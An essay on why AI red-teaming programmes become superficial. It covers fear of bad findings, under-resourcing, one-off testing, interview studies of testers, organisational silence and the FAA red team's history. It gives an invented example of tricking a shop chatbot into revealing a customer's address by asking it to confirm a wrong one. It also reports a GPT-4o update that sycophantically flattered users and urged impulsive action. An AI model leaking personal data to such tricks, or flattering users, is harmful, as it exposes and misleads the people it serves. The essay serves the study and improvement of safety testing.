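# Why AI red-team programmes become superficial: fear of bad findings, too few resources and one-off testing

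## What AI red teaming is and when it becomes superficial

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how it fails before users trigger those failures, maliciously or by accident. The attackers are called the red team. The people who build and defend the system, and who must fix the problems the red team finds, are called the blue team. Most current work concerns generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, which produces new content in response to a request, or prompt. Developers, companies that build products on other firms' models, government institutes and academic groups all run these tests. A red-team programme is the ongoing set of people, budget, rules and follow-up that supports the testing. Some programmes appear to make a system safer but leave it as risky as before, which critics call security theatre.

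In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the name "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea into computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term in the same sense in its glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach*. There, a red team has permission to imitate a potential adversary in order to show the defenders what a successful attack would do and which defences work.

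The term "AI red teaming" became widely known in 2023. That August, thousands of people at the DEF CON hacker conference signed up to test eight language models. In October, an executive order from President Biden, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Much of the work at DEF CON consisted of typing prompts, and CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, noted at the time that coaxing a chatbot past its restrictions has more in common with stress testing than with breaking into a network. AI and cybersecurity red teaming have remained separate since. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the AI papers reported the preparatory stage in which testers settle scope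 and rules, and none of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component.

### One exercise from start to finish

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, divides a red-teaming exercise into planning, attacking, analysing the outputs and acting on them. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes much the same sequence, based on 26 interviews and three public events. An invented example illustrates each stage.

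Suppose an online furniture shop plans to launch a customer-service chatbot that can look up orders and arrange deliveries. An employee worries that it might give a customer's home address to a stranger. The red team turns this worry into a claim that a test could prove: someone who knows only a customer's name and order number can get the chatbot to reveal that customer's address.

The team then designs the test. It gives the chatbot made-up customer data, so that no real address can leak, and notes the exact version and settings. Like a stranger, the testers get an ordinary chat window and no password. An attack succeeds if a reply contains a customer's street and house number. Before anyone has seen a result, the shop's managers agree that one reproducible success will delay the launch.

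The chatbot doesn't reveal the address when a tester simply asks for it or claims to be the delivery driver. Another tester quotes a wrong address and asks the chatbot to confirm it, and the chatbot replies with the right one. The team drops its other ideas for the afternoon and uses a language model to write 500 variations on this trick. Forty work, an attack success rate of 8 per cent.

The engineers who have to fix the chatbot need more than a percentage, so the red team writes up a finding, which is a documented failure or weakness that testing has shown to exist. The write-up includes the full conversations, the version, the number of attempts, the harm a stranger could do and the name of the person responsible for the repair. The engineers then cut off the chatbot's access to addresses until a customer has logged in. They choose this over having the blue team add a standing instruction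 never to reveal addresses, because a cleverer prompt might get round the instruction. A change that removes or reduces the problem in a finding is called remediation.

The red team then repeats all 500 prompts, tries new ones aimed at the repair, and checks that honest customers can still change a delivery. The chatbot no longer reveals street addresses, but it still tells strangers which collection point is nearest to the customer. This narrows a home down to a few streets, so the team writes a smaller finding about it. Majumdar and colleagues think this loop of tracking, repair and verification separates red teaming from a performance.

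Ofcom estimated the work involved in a larger hypothetical case, in which a social media service tests a chatbot for eating-disorder content with 10,000 prompts. The total was 143 person-days, with 55 spent running the attacks and 88 on planning, analysis and writing-up. This excludes the work of adding new safeguards, which is what protects users. Ofcom says red teaming is not itself a mitigation and warns that firms eager to launch may skip fixing the problems it finds.

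### What a result can show

The furniture shop now knows that one version of its chatbot leaked addresses, but not whether the repaired version is safe. According to CSET (2025), in an article that grew out of a workshop on AI testing, red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but cannot guarantee that it has none.

A single reply containing an address proves that the chatbot can leak, but 500 harmless replies don't prove that it can't. If every attack has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. After 500 straight failures, the shop could therefore rule out with 95 per cent confidence only success rates above about 0.6 per cent. At a rate just below that, a million such attempts would still produce nearly 6,000 leaks. The true rate could be higher, because the calculation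 assumes that future attackers will use the same stock of tricks as the red team, while real attackers look for tricks the team missed.

A clean result still has some value, but how much depends on the effort behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that flaws often evade detection, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources. Several weeks of failed attacks by skilled testers with wide access are real evidence that a system is robust, while an afternoon of failed attacks through a chat window is hardly any. A published statement that testers found no serious problems could describe either.

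CSET adds that a result is a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions and can go out of date when the system changes. But people tend to hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe. According to CSET, red teaming measures security but does not improve it. This is consistent with NIST's more hopeful definition once the blue team is included, because any improvement comes from how the defenders use the measurement.

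### The warning about security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the best-known academic study of what companies called red teaming, is now dated. It examined six industry cases: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the DEF CON event. It also surveyed 104 research papers, whose methods ranged from people typing prompts by hand to algorithms that altered a prompt until the model failed.

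The six cases had little in common except that they were all called red teaming. One exercise on Claude 2 looked for risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. OpenAI and Microsoft used early results to decide where to look next; other organisers ran a single round. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, whereas two of the cases involved six to seven months of testing before release. Follow-up was the least clear part. All six exercises exposed problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Developers proposed or made fixes, but often gave so little detail that Feffer and colleagues could not judge whether the fixes were adequate.

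They concluded from this that vague follow-up could reduce red teaming to "an approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the exercise as an assurance without saying what it found or fixed. They also warned that treating red teaming as an answer to every worry about a model's safety "verges on security theater". The review relied on public documents, and they acknowledged that companies may do far more than they disclose, so the evidence shows only that an outsider in 2024 could not tell a serious exercise from an empty one. They also credited red teaming, in every case, with exposing harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss.

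Agreement on method has hardly grown since. Participants in CSET's workshop acknowledged that the field had no best practices. After testing more than 100 products, Microsoft's red team acknowledged in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that many questions about how to run such operations remained open. People also disagree about the term "red teaming" itself. A cybersecurity practitioner told Singh and colleagues that people in security dislike it when others apply the term to tests of fairness or ethics. Practitioners whom Ren and colleagues interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) defined their own jobs in different ways, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) still calls the term overly broad.

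The most detailed recent evidence comes from a follow-up with the same lead author, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions to testers varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, the use of examples and whether they defined harm. They then ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models, changing only the instructions. Naming a different type of harm changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for switching to a different model. The attackers were language models, so the figures may not apply to human teams. But if they are even roughly right, whether an exercise finds few problems may depend nearly as much on the instructions as on the system, and an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it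 never prescribed".

Approaches to AI red teaming share a broad sequence of steps, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) also identifies a shared aim of covering as many of a system's possible harms as testers can. In April 2025, ISO/IEC began a project to develop a formal standard, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, which is to set out definitions, risks and methods for red teaming. But Singh and colleagues argue that military red teams are useful partly because they stand outside standard procedure, and that a checklist would make them less effective. A standard form also would not guarantee that an exercise mattered, since an organisation can follow it exactly and then ignore the result.

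### A test of superficiality

A better guide is a question about the set-up: could the exercise, as the organisation arranged it, have changed any decision?

Suppose an airline and a rail operator are each about to launch the same chatbot. Their red teams produce identical reports, with 500 attacks, 40 successes, one serious finding (the chatbot leaks addresses) and one recommended repair. The airline receives its report three weeks before launch. Its head of customer service has agreed in writing that a reproducible leak of personal data stops the launch, and two engineers have kept two weeks free for repairs. The rail operator receives its report the evening before a launch it has already advertised. Nobody who reads the report has the authority to move the date, and the engineers are busy until the next quarter. If the chatbot leaked payment details instead, the airline would delay its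 launch, but the rail operator would still go ahead. The rail operator's exercise is superficial, however skilled its testers are, because the findings cannot affect the launch, and a reader could not tell this from the report alone.

"Could have" matters here because a sound exercise may find nothing serious and rightly leave the plan unchanged. "Any decision" includes repairing a system, restricting who uses it, monitoring it more closely or aiming the next round of tests elsewhere. So the fact that none of the six cases of 2024 led to a blocked release is weak evidence that those exercises were superficial. Stronger responses do occur. Ofcom reports that OpenAI limited the release of Voice Engine, a synthetic speech tool, after small tests showed a high risk of misuse.

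Red teaming can be superficial even when a manager has full power to stop a launch, if the testers had no realistic chance of finding a reason to stop it. Feffer and colleagues observed that an internal team may have a conflict of interest that keeps it from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team that would recommend this often has no power to block it.

Public red-teaming events are harder to judge. They mostly let people try systems that companies have already built, and Singh and colleagues note that part of their value lies in teaching the public how such systems fail. An event can do this without being able to delay a release, but it becomes superficial if a company later cites it as a reason to trust the product.

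Applying the test requires documents that outsiders seldom see, showing the threshold managers set before the results came in, the launch schedule, who can block the launch, and how much time engineers have set aside for fixes.

### Three organisational failures, and the technical limits

Organisations commonly end up in or near the rail operator's position in three ways. The first is fear of discovery, a reluctance to test thoroughly because of the harm a bad finding would do to the organisation or the people in it. The second is under-resourcing, which means giving testers too little time, staff, computing power, access or authority to answer the question they have been given. The third is treating a point-in-time test as a lasting verdict, when its result describes only one version of a system in one set-up on one occasion.

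These three causes are matters of choice, unlike the technical limits of testing. Even a well-funded programme that tests all year round and does not fear bad findings would face those limits. No team can try every prompt. One of Ofcom's interviewees said that reviewers often reach a saturation point after 20 hours of looking at outputs. UK law makes it a crime to produce child sexual abuse material, so testers cannot directly check whether an image generator will make it. Some weaknesses have no known fix even after testers find them. Sinha and colleagues point to adversarial examples, inputs that attackers craft to fool a model, which more than a decade of research on image classifiers has not solved.

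It can be hard to tell whether red teaming is superficial when a flaw it found stays unfixed. The blue team may have no fix to apply, or nobody may have asked it to look for one, and outsiders may not know which. But an organisation still has decisions to make about a flaw it can't fix. Sinha and colleagues recommend layers of other safeguards around a model that can't be fully secured, and Ofcom advises firms to keep open the option of cancelling a release.

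## Fear of discovery: why an organisation may prefer not to know

An organisation can repair, restrict or monitor a flaw only once it knows about it. But a bad finding can delay a launch, embarrass whoever approved the design and leave a document that a court may read years later. Fear of discovery is the reluctance to look for flaws because of these consequences. An organisation can avoid bad findings as effectively by narrowing the scope of testing, starting late or hinting that testers should go gently as by refusing to test.

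Fear of discovery is only one cause of weak testing. In the invented example of the furniture shop whose chatbot leaked customers' addresses, fear would be the cause if a manager told the testers to stick to ordinary delivery questions because a leak would delay the launch. If the testers had never thought of quoting a wrong address, they would have missed the leak through lack of skill. If the red team called the collection-point leak serious and the engineers replied that a few streets are not an address, they would honestly disagree about severity. And if the shop declined to test whether the chatbot would write rude poems about sofas, it would probably be right that the answer wasn't worth an afternoon's work.

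The manager's decision differs from the one about the verses in what it is meant to avoid. A reasoned refusal avoids the cost of a test that would teach little, while a fearful manager expects to learn something important and dreads the consequences. One rough check is whether the manager would still object if the test were free. Outsiders can seldom apply this check, because a manager can describe almost any refusal as a matter of budget, and may believe it.

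### Company fears and personal fears

The most immediate consequence of a bad finding for a company is usually delay. A missing filter might take a day to add, but a flaw in the basic design can require engineers to redo work they finished months ago. Companies also worry about publicity, and *Organization Matters* notes that the risk to a company's reputation is a strong incentive not to disclose red-teaming results.

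The legal risk is harder to judge, because fear of liability can push a company towards testing or away from it. Courts may treat a company that sold a product it knew to be dangerous more harshly than one that didn't know. In American lawsuits, the other side can also demand internal emails and test reports during discovery, and a report written to jolt engineers into action ("a stranger can get an address in two minutes") can look bad in court. But ignorance is a poor defence where the legal standard is what a careful company should have known, and a company that never tested may look worse than one with a long record of finding and fixing problems.

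People inside the company have their own reasons to avoid bad findings. A manager who promised a launch date loses standing, and perhaps salary, as soon as the launch is delayed, while an undiscovered flaw may do its damage after that manager has changed jobs. A tester who presses a finding uses up goodwill with engineers whose help the next project will need, and gets little credit for preventing a leak. So a test that would be good for the company may still have no support inside it. But a head of security who wants a bigger team may welcome a finding that the board dreads.

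### An illustrative model

A calculation with invented numbers shows when a company would rather not test its chatbot, even if nobody there is timid or dishonest. Suppose the test costs 1 unit and there is a 0.2 chance that the chatbot has a serious flaw. If the company releases the chatbot without repairing the flaw, there is a 0.1 chance that the flaw becomes public, which would cost the company 100 units. Assume for now that the test always finds the flaw and that repairs always work.

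Not testing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2. Testing costs 1, plus a 0.2 chance of paying for a repair. Late in development, when a repair costs 10, the expected total is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. Early on, when a repair costs 1, the total is 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2. A company that counts only its own costs would therefore test early, but if it had left testing until late, it would not test at all. Testing lowers its expected costs only when a repair costs less than 5.

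If the company tests for the flaw and then releases it unrepaired, the cost is 1 + 2 = 3. This is worse for the company than not testing, whatever the numbers, because it runs the same risk of exposure and has also paid for the test. If exposure costs more when a court can see that the company knew, say 300 instead of 100, the total rises to 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 300 = 7.

A company has a financial reason to test only if a finding could change what it does. Managers who have already ruled out delaying a release save money by not testing, so the reluctance to test can come after the decision not to repair. A company that doesn't intend to repair anything may still test so that it can say it did, but it then has a reason to prefer a gentle test that finds nothing.

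In this example, heavier penalties for known flaws give a company that has tested a strong reason to repair, but they don't encourage it to test, because not testing still costs 2. A higher chance of exposure works better. If it doubles to 0.2, not testing costs 4, while even a late test followed by an expensive repair costs only 3.

Test quality also matters. If a test catches only half of all serious flaws, early testing costs 1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10) = 2.1, slightly more than not looking. A manager who has seen only weak tests could reasonably conclude that testing is a waste of money.

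The calculation so far leaves out harm to customers. Suppose an unrepaired flaw does them 60 units of harm on average, whether or not anyone traces the leak to the shop, and the shop never pays for this harm. That adds 0.2 × 60 = 12 units of expected harm to each choice that leaves the flaw in place.

| Choice | Cost to the company | Cost including harm to customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not test | 2 | 14 |
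| Test late and repair | 3 | 3 |
| Test early and repair | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Test and release unrepaired | 3 | 15 |

A late test costs the company 1 more than not testing, but it saves everyone taken together 11. This also makes it harder to distinguish fear of discovery from a reasoned decision that a test is not worth its cost. The company's arithmetic is correct for the costs it includes, but it deserves suspicion when the cost of repair decided the matter, and when nobody counted the people the flaw would hurt.

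### What red teamers in China described

Real managers rarely write such sums down. Some of the best evidence of how they behave comes from the people who test AI for them. For *Organization Matters* (November 2025), Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work on generative AI. They found the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to recommend others. They left out two people who tested AI in textile factories because that work concerned faulty cloth rather than harm to users.

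The researchers used the first two interviews to refine the questions. The other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average and covered daily routines, methods, relations with colleagues and the strain of looking at harmful material. Two coders each read five to ten transcripts independently, labelled what they found and settled their differences by discussion. The analysis produced 266 labels in 31 categories, from which the researchers drew three "organizational dynamics" that hold red teaming back.

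The paper calls the first one resistance, meaning that an organisation opposes the changes a finding would require. Timing contributed a lot to this, because red teaming often began only after the software was complete (a count of 11) and sometimes just before public release (a count of 4). One tester at an outsourcing firm recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid a lot of trouble later. Another participant tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually. Its early results fell short of the standard for Apple's App Store, and colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

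The most detailed account concerns weather-prediction software. The testers first got the system to produce invented disaster warnings with some entertaining touches, which the leadership thought might work as social media promotion. Then the team got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The defenders couldn't repair this weakness because it lay in the architecture. Leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, though Ren and colleagues attribute the anger to "leadership" in one passage and to clients in another. The difference matters because an outsourced tester who upsets a client may lose the contract. Either way, the mood changed when the testers exposed a flaw that was expensive to repair, much as the model would predict.

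The paper calls the second dynamic "mediocracy". An organisation is willing to fix only its worst problems, and only far enough to keep regulators away. An engineer at an e-commerce company explained that violations are common in the industry, that regulators are unlikely to single out one firm, and that being the safest would spoil the customer's experience. The company therefore aimed to be the "second least" compliant. In the model's terms, the engineer was describing a low chance of exposure. Ranking oneself against competitors is a further problem, because if every firm aimed for second-last place, the worst firm would set the standard for all.

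Organisations that tested only to the regulatory minimum often used keyword lists. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four colleagues divided up a similar list to check the comments that an AI system wrote under users' posts, and they discussed only the assigned words. Such a test is cheap, and a regulator can easily check that it took place. But a chatbot could pass by avoiding every listed word while giving dangerous advice in other words, and nobody would have looked for it. A keyword list can therefore keep a company from finding problems it would rather not know about, even if nobody designed it to.

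The third dynamic, inertia, is a weaker example of fear. Here a red team finds little because its working environment discourages thorough testing. One participant thought that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to attack it in predictable ways that its defences already cover. Another had a manager who told the team to use its imagination and skip any trick already documented online, on the assumption that the engineers would have fixed it. Nobody in these accounts seems afraid of what testing might find. The manager was probably just wrong to assume that published tricks no longer work, which is closer to poor method than to fear.

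Many of the accounts involved differences in rank. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The tester whose boss wanted the blue team to win also described steady social pressure from being outnumbered and an early warning not to be too harsh. Under these conditions, findings can go unreported without anyone forbidding them, because even an intern can see the risk of telling a room of senior engineers that their design is unsound.

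Some accounts were more positive. A team that built an AI system for psychological therapy arranged for human counsellors to support test users who showed signs of distress, which it saw as its duty. Two university researchers said that testers in their position often report their findings directly to regulators.

The study's sample is small and young, with an average age of 26, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Several were university researchers, who have no product to launch. Recruiting through acquaintances can bring in people with similar complaints. The bosses in the stories did not give their own accounts, and the one who wanted the blue team to win may have been trying to keep the peace between two teams that had to work together. China's content rules also shape what companies there test for. The interviews are good evidence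 that these pressures exist and of how testers experience them, but they can't show how common the pressures are in China, let alone at the large American developers.

### Organisational silence

Research on other workplaces offers an older explanation for why bad news does not reach senior managers. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued that powerful forces in many organisations cause employees to withhold information about problems. They focused less on why one person keeps quiet than on why nearly everyone in an organisation might do so at once.

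*Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's shorter version for general readers, starts with senior managers who find criticism threatening, particularly from below. Many also hold unspoken beliefs that employees look after themselves first, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers keep decisions to themselves, set up few channels for criticism and show irritation when they receive it. Employees talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. They may exaggerate, such as by blaming a colleague's missed promotion on an unpopular opinion, but the story still spreads. Managers then hear no complaints and assume that all is well. An organisation can misread a clean red-team report in the same way.

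In a theoretical article published in 2000, Morrison and Milliken expected silence to be more likely in tall hierarchies, in fiercely competitive markets where resources are shrinking, and where people strongly accept authority. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 part-time MBA students who worked full time in fields such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four of them (85 per cent) had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Twenty-six of those 34 suggested that colleagues knew about the issue and felt just as uncomfortable raising it.

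Nine of the 40 people (22.5 per cent) mentioned retaliation or punishment, such as dismissal or a lost promotion. More feared a label such as "troublemaker" (30 per cent) or damage to relationships they relied on (27.5 per cent). A quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference, and about a third pointed to their own lack of rank or experience. One man at a non-profit organisation gave an example close to a red team's concerns: "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything."

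The Chinese interviews fit parts of this theory well. The testers were junior, their bosses hinted at displeasure, and one engineer said that firms trying to catch up cared mainly about avoiding mistakes and keeping their users. The weather-software testers also had reason to think further effort was futile, because the defenders could not fix what the testers had found.

But those testers did report the problem, and the leadership understood it and stopped the attacks. Organisational silence describes employees who can choose whether to raise a problem, whereas a red team's job is to report problems. Discouraging the report is often too late, so managers who don't want bad news have to influence the test itself, through its scope, its timing or how hard the team tries. The hint to let the blue team win is therefore the closest match to the theory, because a tester who takes it will find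 less and have less to keep quiet about. The theory would predict that the weather-software team held back on its next project, but the interviews do not establish whether it did.

There are competing explanations for the managers' behaviour. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* suggests that managers may avoid employees' ideas because they lack the authority to act on them and because their employers reward short-term results. It adds that confident managers often fail to ask for feedback too, which would be odd if feeling threatened were the main cause. This explanation fits a product manager with a fixed launch date at least as well as feeling threatened does. It also suggests a different remedy, since training managers to welcome criticism would achieve little if they still could not move the date.

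"Fear" may be too strong a word for what many employees feel. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* summarises four studies by James Detert and Amy Edmondson, which found that people sometimes keep quiet because speaking up seems out of place, even when they feel no sharp sense of danger. A junior tester, for example, may feel that it isn't an intern's business to question the architecture.

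### How common is silence among AI workers?

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent cited fear of losing company shares.

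This number is weak evidence. Readers can't tell from the headline percentages who answered, how the agency found them or whether they build AI systems. The question also covered any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, so someone who didn't object to an overoptimistic sales slide would count the same as someone who withheld evidence of a dangerous flaw.

Even taken at face value, the 82 per cent would not show that AI workers are unusually silent. Milliken and her colleagues got 85 per cent from MBA students in ordinary businesses, using a somewhat different question. Their figure is also rough, since the 40 students were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error running from about 71 to 93 per cent. A newspaper column, quoted by the university in NYU Stern's *Vice Dean Morrison & Prof. Milliken's research on organizational silence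 is featured* (2013), misdescribed the students as "executives across industries". The two figures support only the conclusion that most people say yes when researchers ask whether they have ever kept quiet about something important at work.

HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* reports another commercial survey, in which the AI company Writer found that 28 per cent of employees who use AI at work had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally, because they feared retaliation. These employees can notice failures that a red team missed, but they do not decide what to test before release.

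The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for the protection of employees in AI, has developed a better-designed survey of AI developers with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. The survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what stops them from speaking up and how their employers evaluate concerns. To screen out impostors, it includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report. The results could still overstate how common silence is, because people with a concern have more reason to respond.

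Many AI workers have spoken up. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July 2026, amid growing worry about the technology's dangers. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. OpenAI published a revised policy in January 2026 that it says protects employees' right to raise issues, including about AI safety (OpenAI, 2026).

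These examples suggest that AI workers are not too frightened to speak out, but signing a letter with a thousand others is much safer than telling one's own manager that next week's product has a serious flaw. AIWI has documented 6 cases in which AI insiders raised concerns under their own names and 16 in which they did so anonymously, and it observes that anonymous disclosures through journalists now happen far more often than named ones. Someone may feel free to warn the public about AI in general and still be lenient about a system that a colleague is about to launch.

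## How bad findings are softened, stopped or ignored

A tester's report of a flaw only helps if it reaches somebody who can act on it. Suppose the furniture shop launches its chatbot, a stranger uses it to get a customer's address, and an investigator asks why nobody prevented this. The shop could have failed at any of five points. Its testers may never have looked for address leaks. They may have seen one and not written it down, or written it down in a report that went no higher than the project manager. The managing director may have read the report and done nothing. Or the shop may have known about the leak and not told its customers or anyone else outside the company.

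All five look the same to the customer whose address was leaked. Each of the five leaves different evidence, and the investigator needs to tell them apart because their remedies have little in common.

| Where the shop loses the problem | Evidence that would show it | Can it be suppression? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody looks for it | A test plan that leaves out an obvious risk, and messages explaining why | No, because there is no finding yet |
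| Nobody writes it down | Raw logs or testers' notes that record a failure missing from the report | Yes |
| Nobody passes it upward | Successive drafts, and the briefing that the decision-makers received | Yes |
| Nobody acts on it | Proof that decision-makers had the finding, with no repair, retest or recorded reason | No, because the finding arrived |
| Nobody outside learns of it | A finished report, a list of who received it, and the reasons for holding it back | Sometimes, if outsiders could have acted on it |

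Failure to write down a finding is usually the hardest problem to prove. If the test software saves every conversation, an investigator can compare the saved attacks with the report. Without such a log, the investigator may have to rely on people's conflicting memories.

A finding can also reach senior managers in words too mild to alarm them. Suppose a tester reports that a stranger can get a customer's street address and that 40 of 500 attempts worked. The team leader summarises this as "a privacy weakness under adversarial prompting", and the slide for the managing director reads "minor privacy issues, fix in progress". Each version is a defensible summary of the one before, but a managing director who sees only the slide won't know that strangers can get customers' addresses or how often the attempts worked.

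### Which losses count as suppression

Suppression means stopping, softening or withholding a finding so that it does not reach the people who could act on it. If a manager excludes address leaks from testing, there is no finding to suppress. The manager may fear what testing would find, and the outcome may be worse than suppression because nobody knows about the flaw. A managing director who reads a clear report and ignores it has neglected it or made a bad decision, but has not suppressed it.

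The words "so that" also mean that suppression requires a purpose. If a report goes unread because two departments use different filing systems, the shop has lost it without anyone suppressing it. Purpose is hard to prove, because people seldom write down that they are burying a report and an innocent explanation is nearly always available.

Stopping a test halfway is a borderline case of suppression. A manager who does this prevents further findings, but suppresses the existing ones only if he or she leaves them out of the report.

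### The FAA's red team before September 2001

The fullest public record of a red team whose findings led to little change comes from airport security. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up its red team in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Groups of four to eight agents travelled to airports unannounced and tried to get past security. They hid imitation bombs among clutter in bags, as a terrorist might, whereas the FAA's local offices ran tests with uncluttered bags, in which an X-ray operator could easily see the bomb.

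Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the leaders of the FAA's red team, filed a whistleblower complaint about a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, Dzakovic (2003) told the national commission on the attacks that the team had breached security up to 90 per cent of the time and that the FAA had suppressed its warnings. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation investigated the complaint, and the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, sent the results to the President. The inspector general agreed that the red team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence. He found that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme and so endangered the public, but he did not find that managers had deliberately covered anything up.

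According to the inspector general, officials at headquarters responded to the findings by sending airlines letters of correction and imposing some fines, but they did not track whether anyone had fixed the problems. They also did not routinely show the letters to the local offices, which were supposed to check on repairs. The red team had no standing instruction to retest. The same kinds of test kept failing for years, which is strong evidence of a failure to act.

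Dzakovic's more specific allegations are about findings being lost at other stages, and the evidence on them is mixed. In 1996 the red team sent imitation bombs through the checked-baggage system at Frankfurt, and screeners missed the first 13. The FAA paused the test for a few months so that the airlines could improve, but the screeners then missed another 18. The head of FAA security ended the exercise at that point, short of the planned 60 attempts. Dzakovic testified that nobody fixed the problem and that the team never returned to retest.

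Ending the test was reasonable on statistical grounds. After 31 misses in a row, the true miss rate was very probably above 90 per cent, so the FAA would have learned little from another 29 suitcases. The head of security had also set out the results in a letter to the German authorities, which makes it less likely that the aim was to hide them. The inspector general added that the FAA had expected poor results and wanted them in order to persuade Congress to pay for better scanners. He also found that a regional manager had used X-ray images of the missed bags to train screeners, and that nobody had told the red team. Dzakovic may therefore have sincerely believed that the FAA had done nothing. A further retest would have shown whether the training worked.

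The allegation closest to suppression concerns San Juan, Puerto Rico, in 1998. Dzakovic said that an airline's station manager had told a colleague, "When it gets this busy, we can't do security." He said his own manager, Leo Boivin, then ordered him to stop testing and leave the remark out of his report. The colleague could not recall the remark, and Boivin denied giving the order. The team did file a report, a local office investigated, and the FAA sent the airline a letter of correction. In his testimony to the commission, Dzakovic described what appears to be the same visit but said his manager had ordered him not to write a report at all. Either order would have been suppression, but Dzakovic's word alone, which varied between accounts, is not enough to establish that one was given.

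Another dispute began in August 1999, when Boivin told the team to notify the FAA's local staff before testing explosives-detection machines. Dzakovic saw this as a way to improve the results, and said that both airports on his next two trips scored 100 per cent. Boivin said that agents had kept finding machines out of order when they arrived, and that he never gave out the exact time of a test. The inspector general compared all the results from before and after the change and found that the failure rate had risen slightly. Dzakovic replied that most agents had ignored the instruction and that the test objects had become harder to spot, so the comparison can't show how notice affected the results where agents gave it.

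Dzakovic also alleged that a policy manager had told him to exclude data from a study of training software for baggage screeners, to make the software seem more effective. Witnesses contradicted each other, and the inspector general could not confirm or refute the allegation, but he found other irregularities in how the study was done.

Dzakovic had reasons to distrust the investigation. He had taken his concerns to the same inspector general's office before the attacks, without result, and he said its investigators did not interview many of his witnesses. One witness who had agreed to an anonymous telephone interview withdrew, citing fear of retaliation. The investigators' failure to prove suppression therefore does not rule it out. But they did use the team's own statistics to check his claim that managers dropped particular kinds of test when failure rates were high. The figures showed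 that the team had kept up all its main kinds of test despite poor results. Officials had also asked for the red team's checkpoint tests of 1997 and 1998 to find out whether the local offices' much better scores were real.

Elaine Kaplan, who headed the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, wrote that the result was the same whether the FAA had suppressed the findings or neglected them. That is true for passengers, but suppression and neglect need different remedies. The Transportation Security Administration, which took over airport security, set up a system to track its testers' recommendations. Tracking helps against neglect, but it does little when a manager tells an agent to leave something out, because whatever is left out never enters the system. The agency also barred former red-team members from its covert testing and presented this as accountability. Kaplan objected that the inspector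 general had faulted the managers above them.

### GPT-4o and the testers who felt something was off

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's review of what went wrong.

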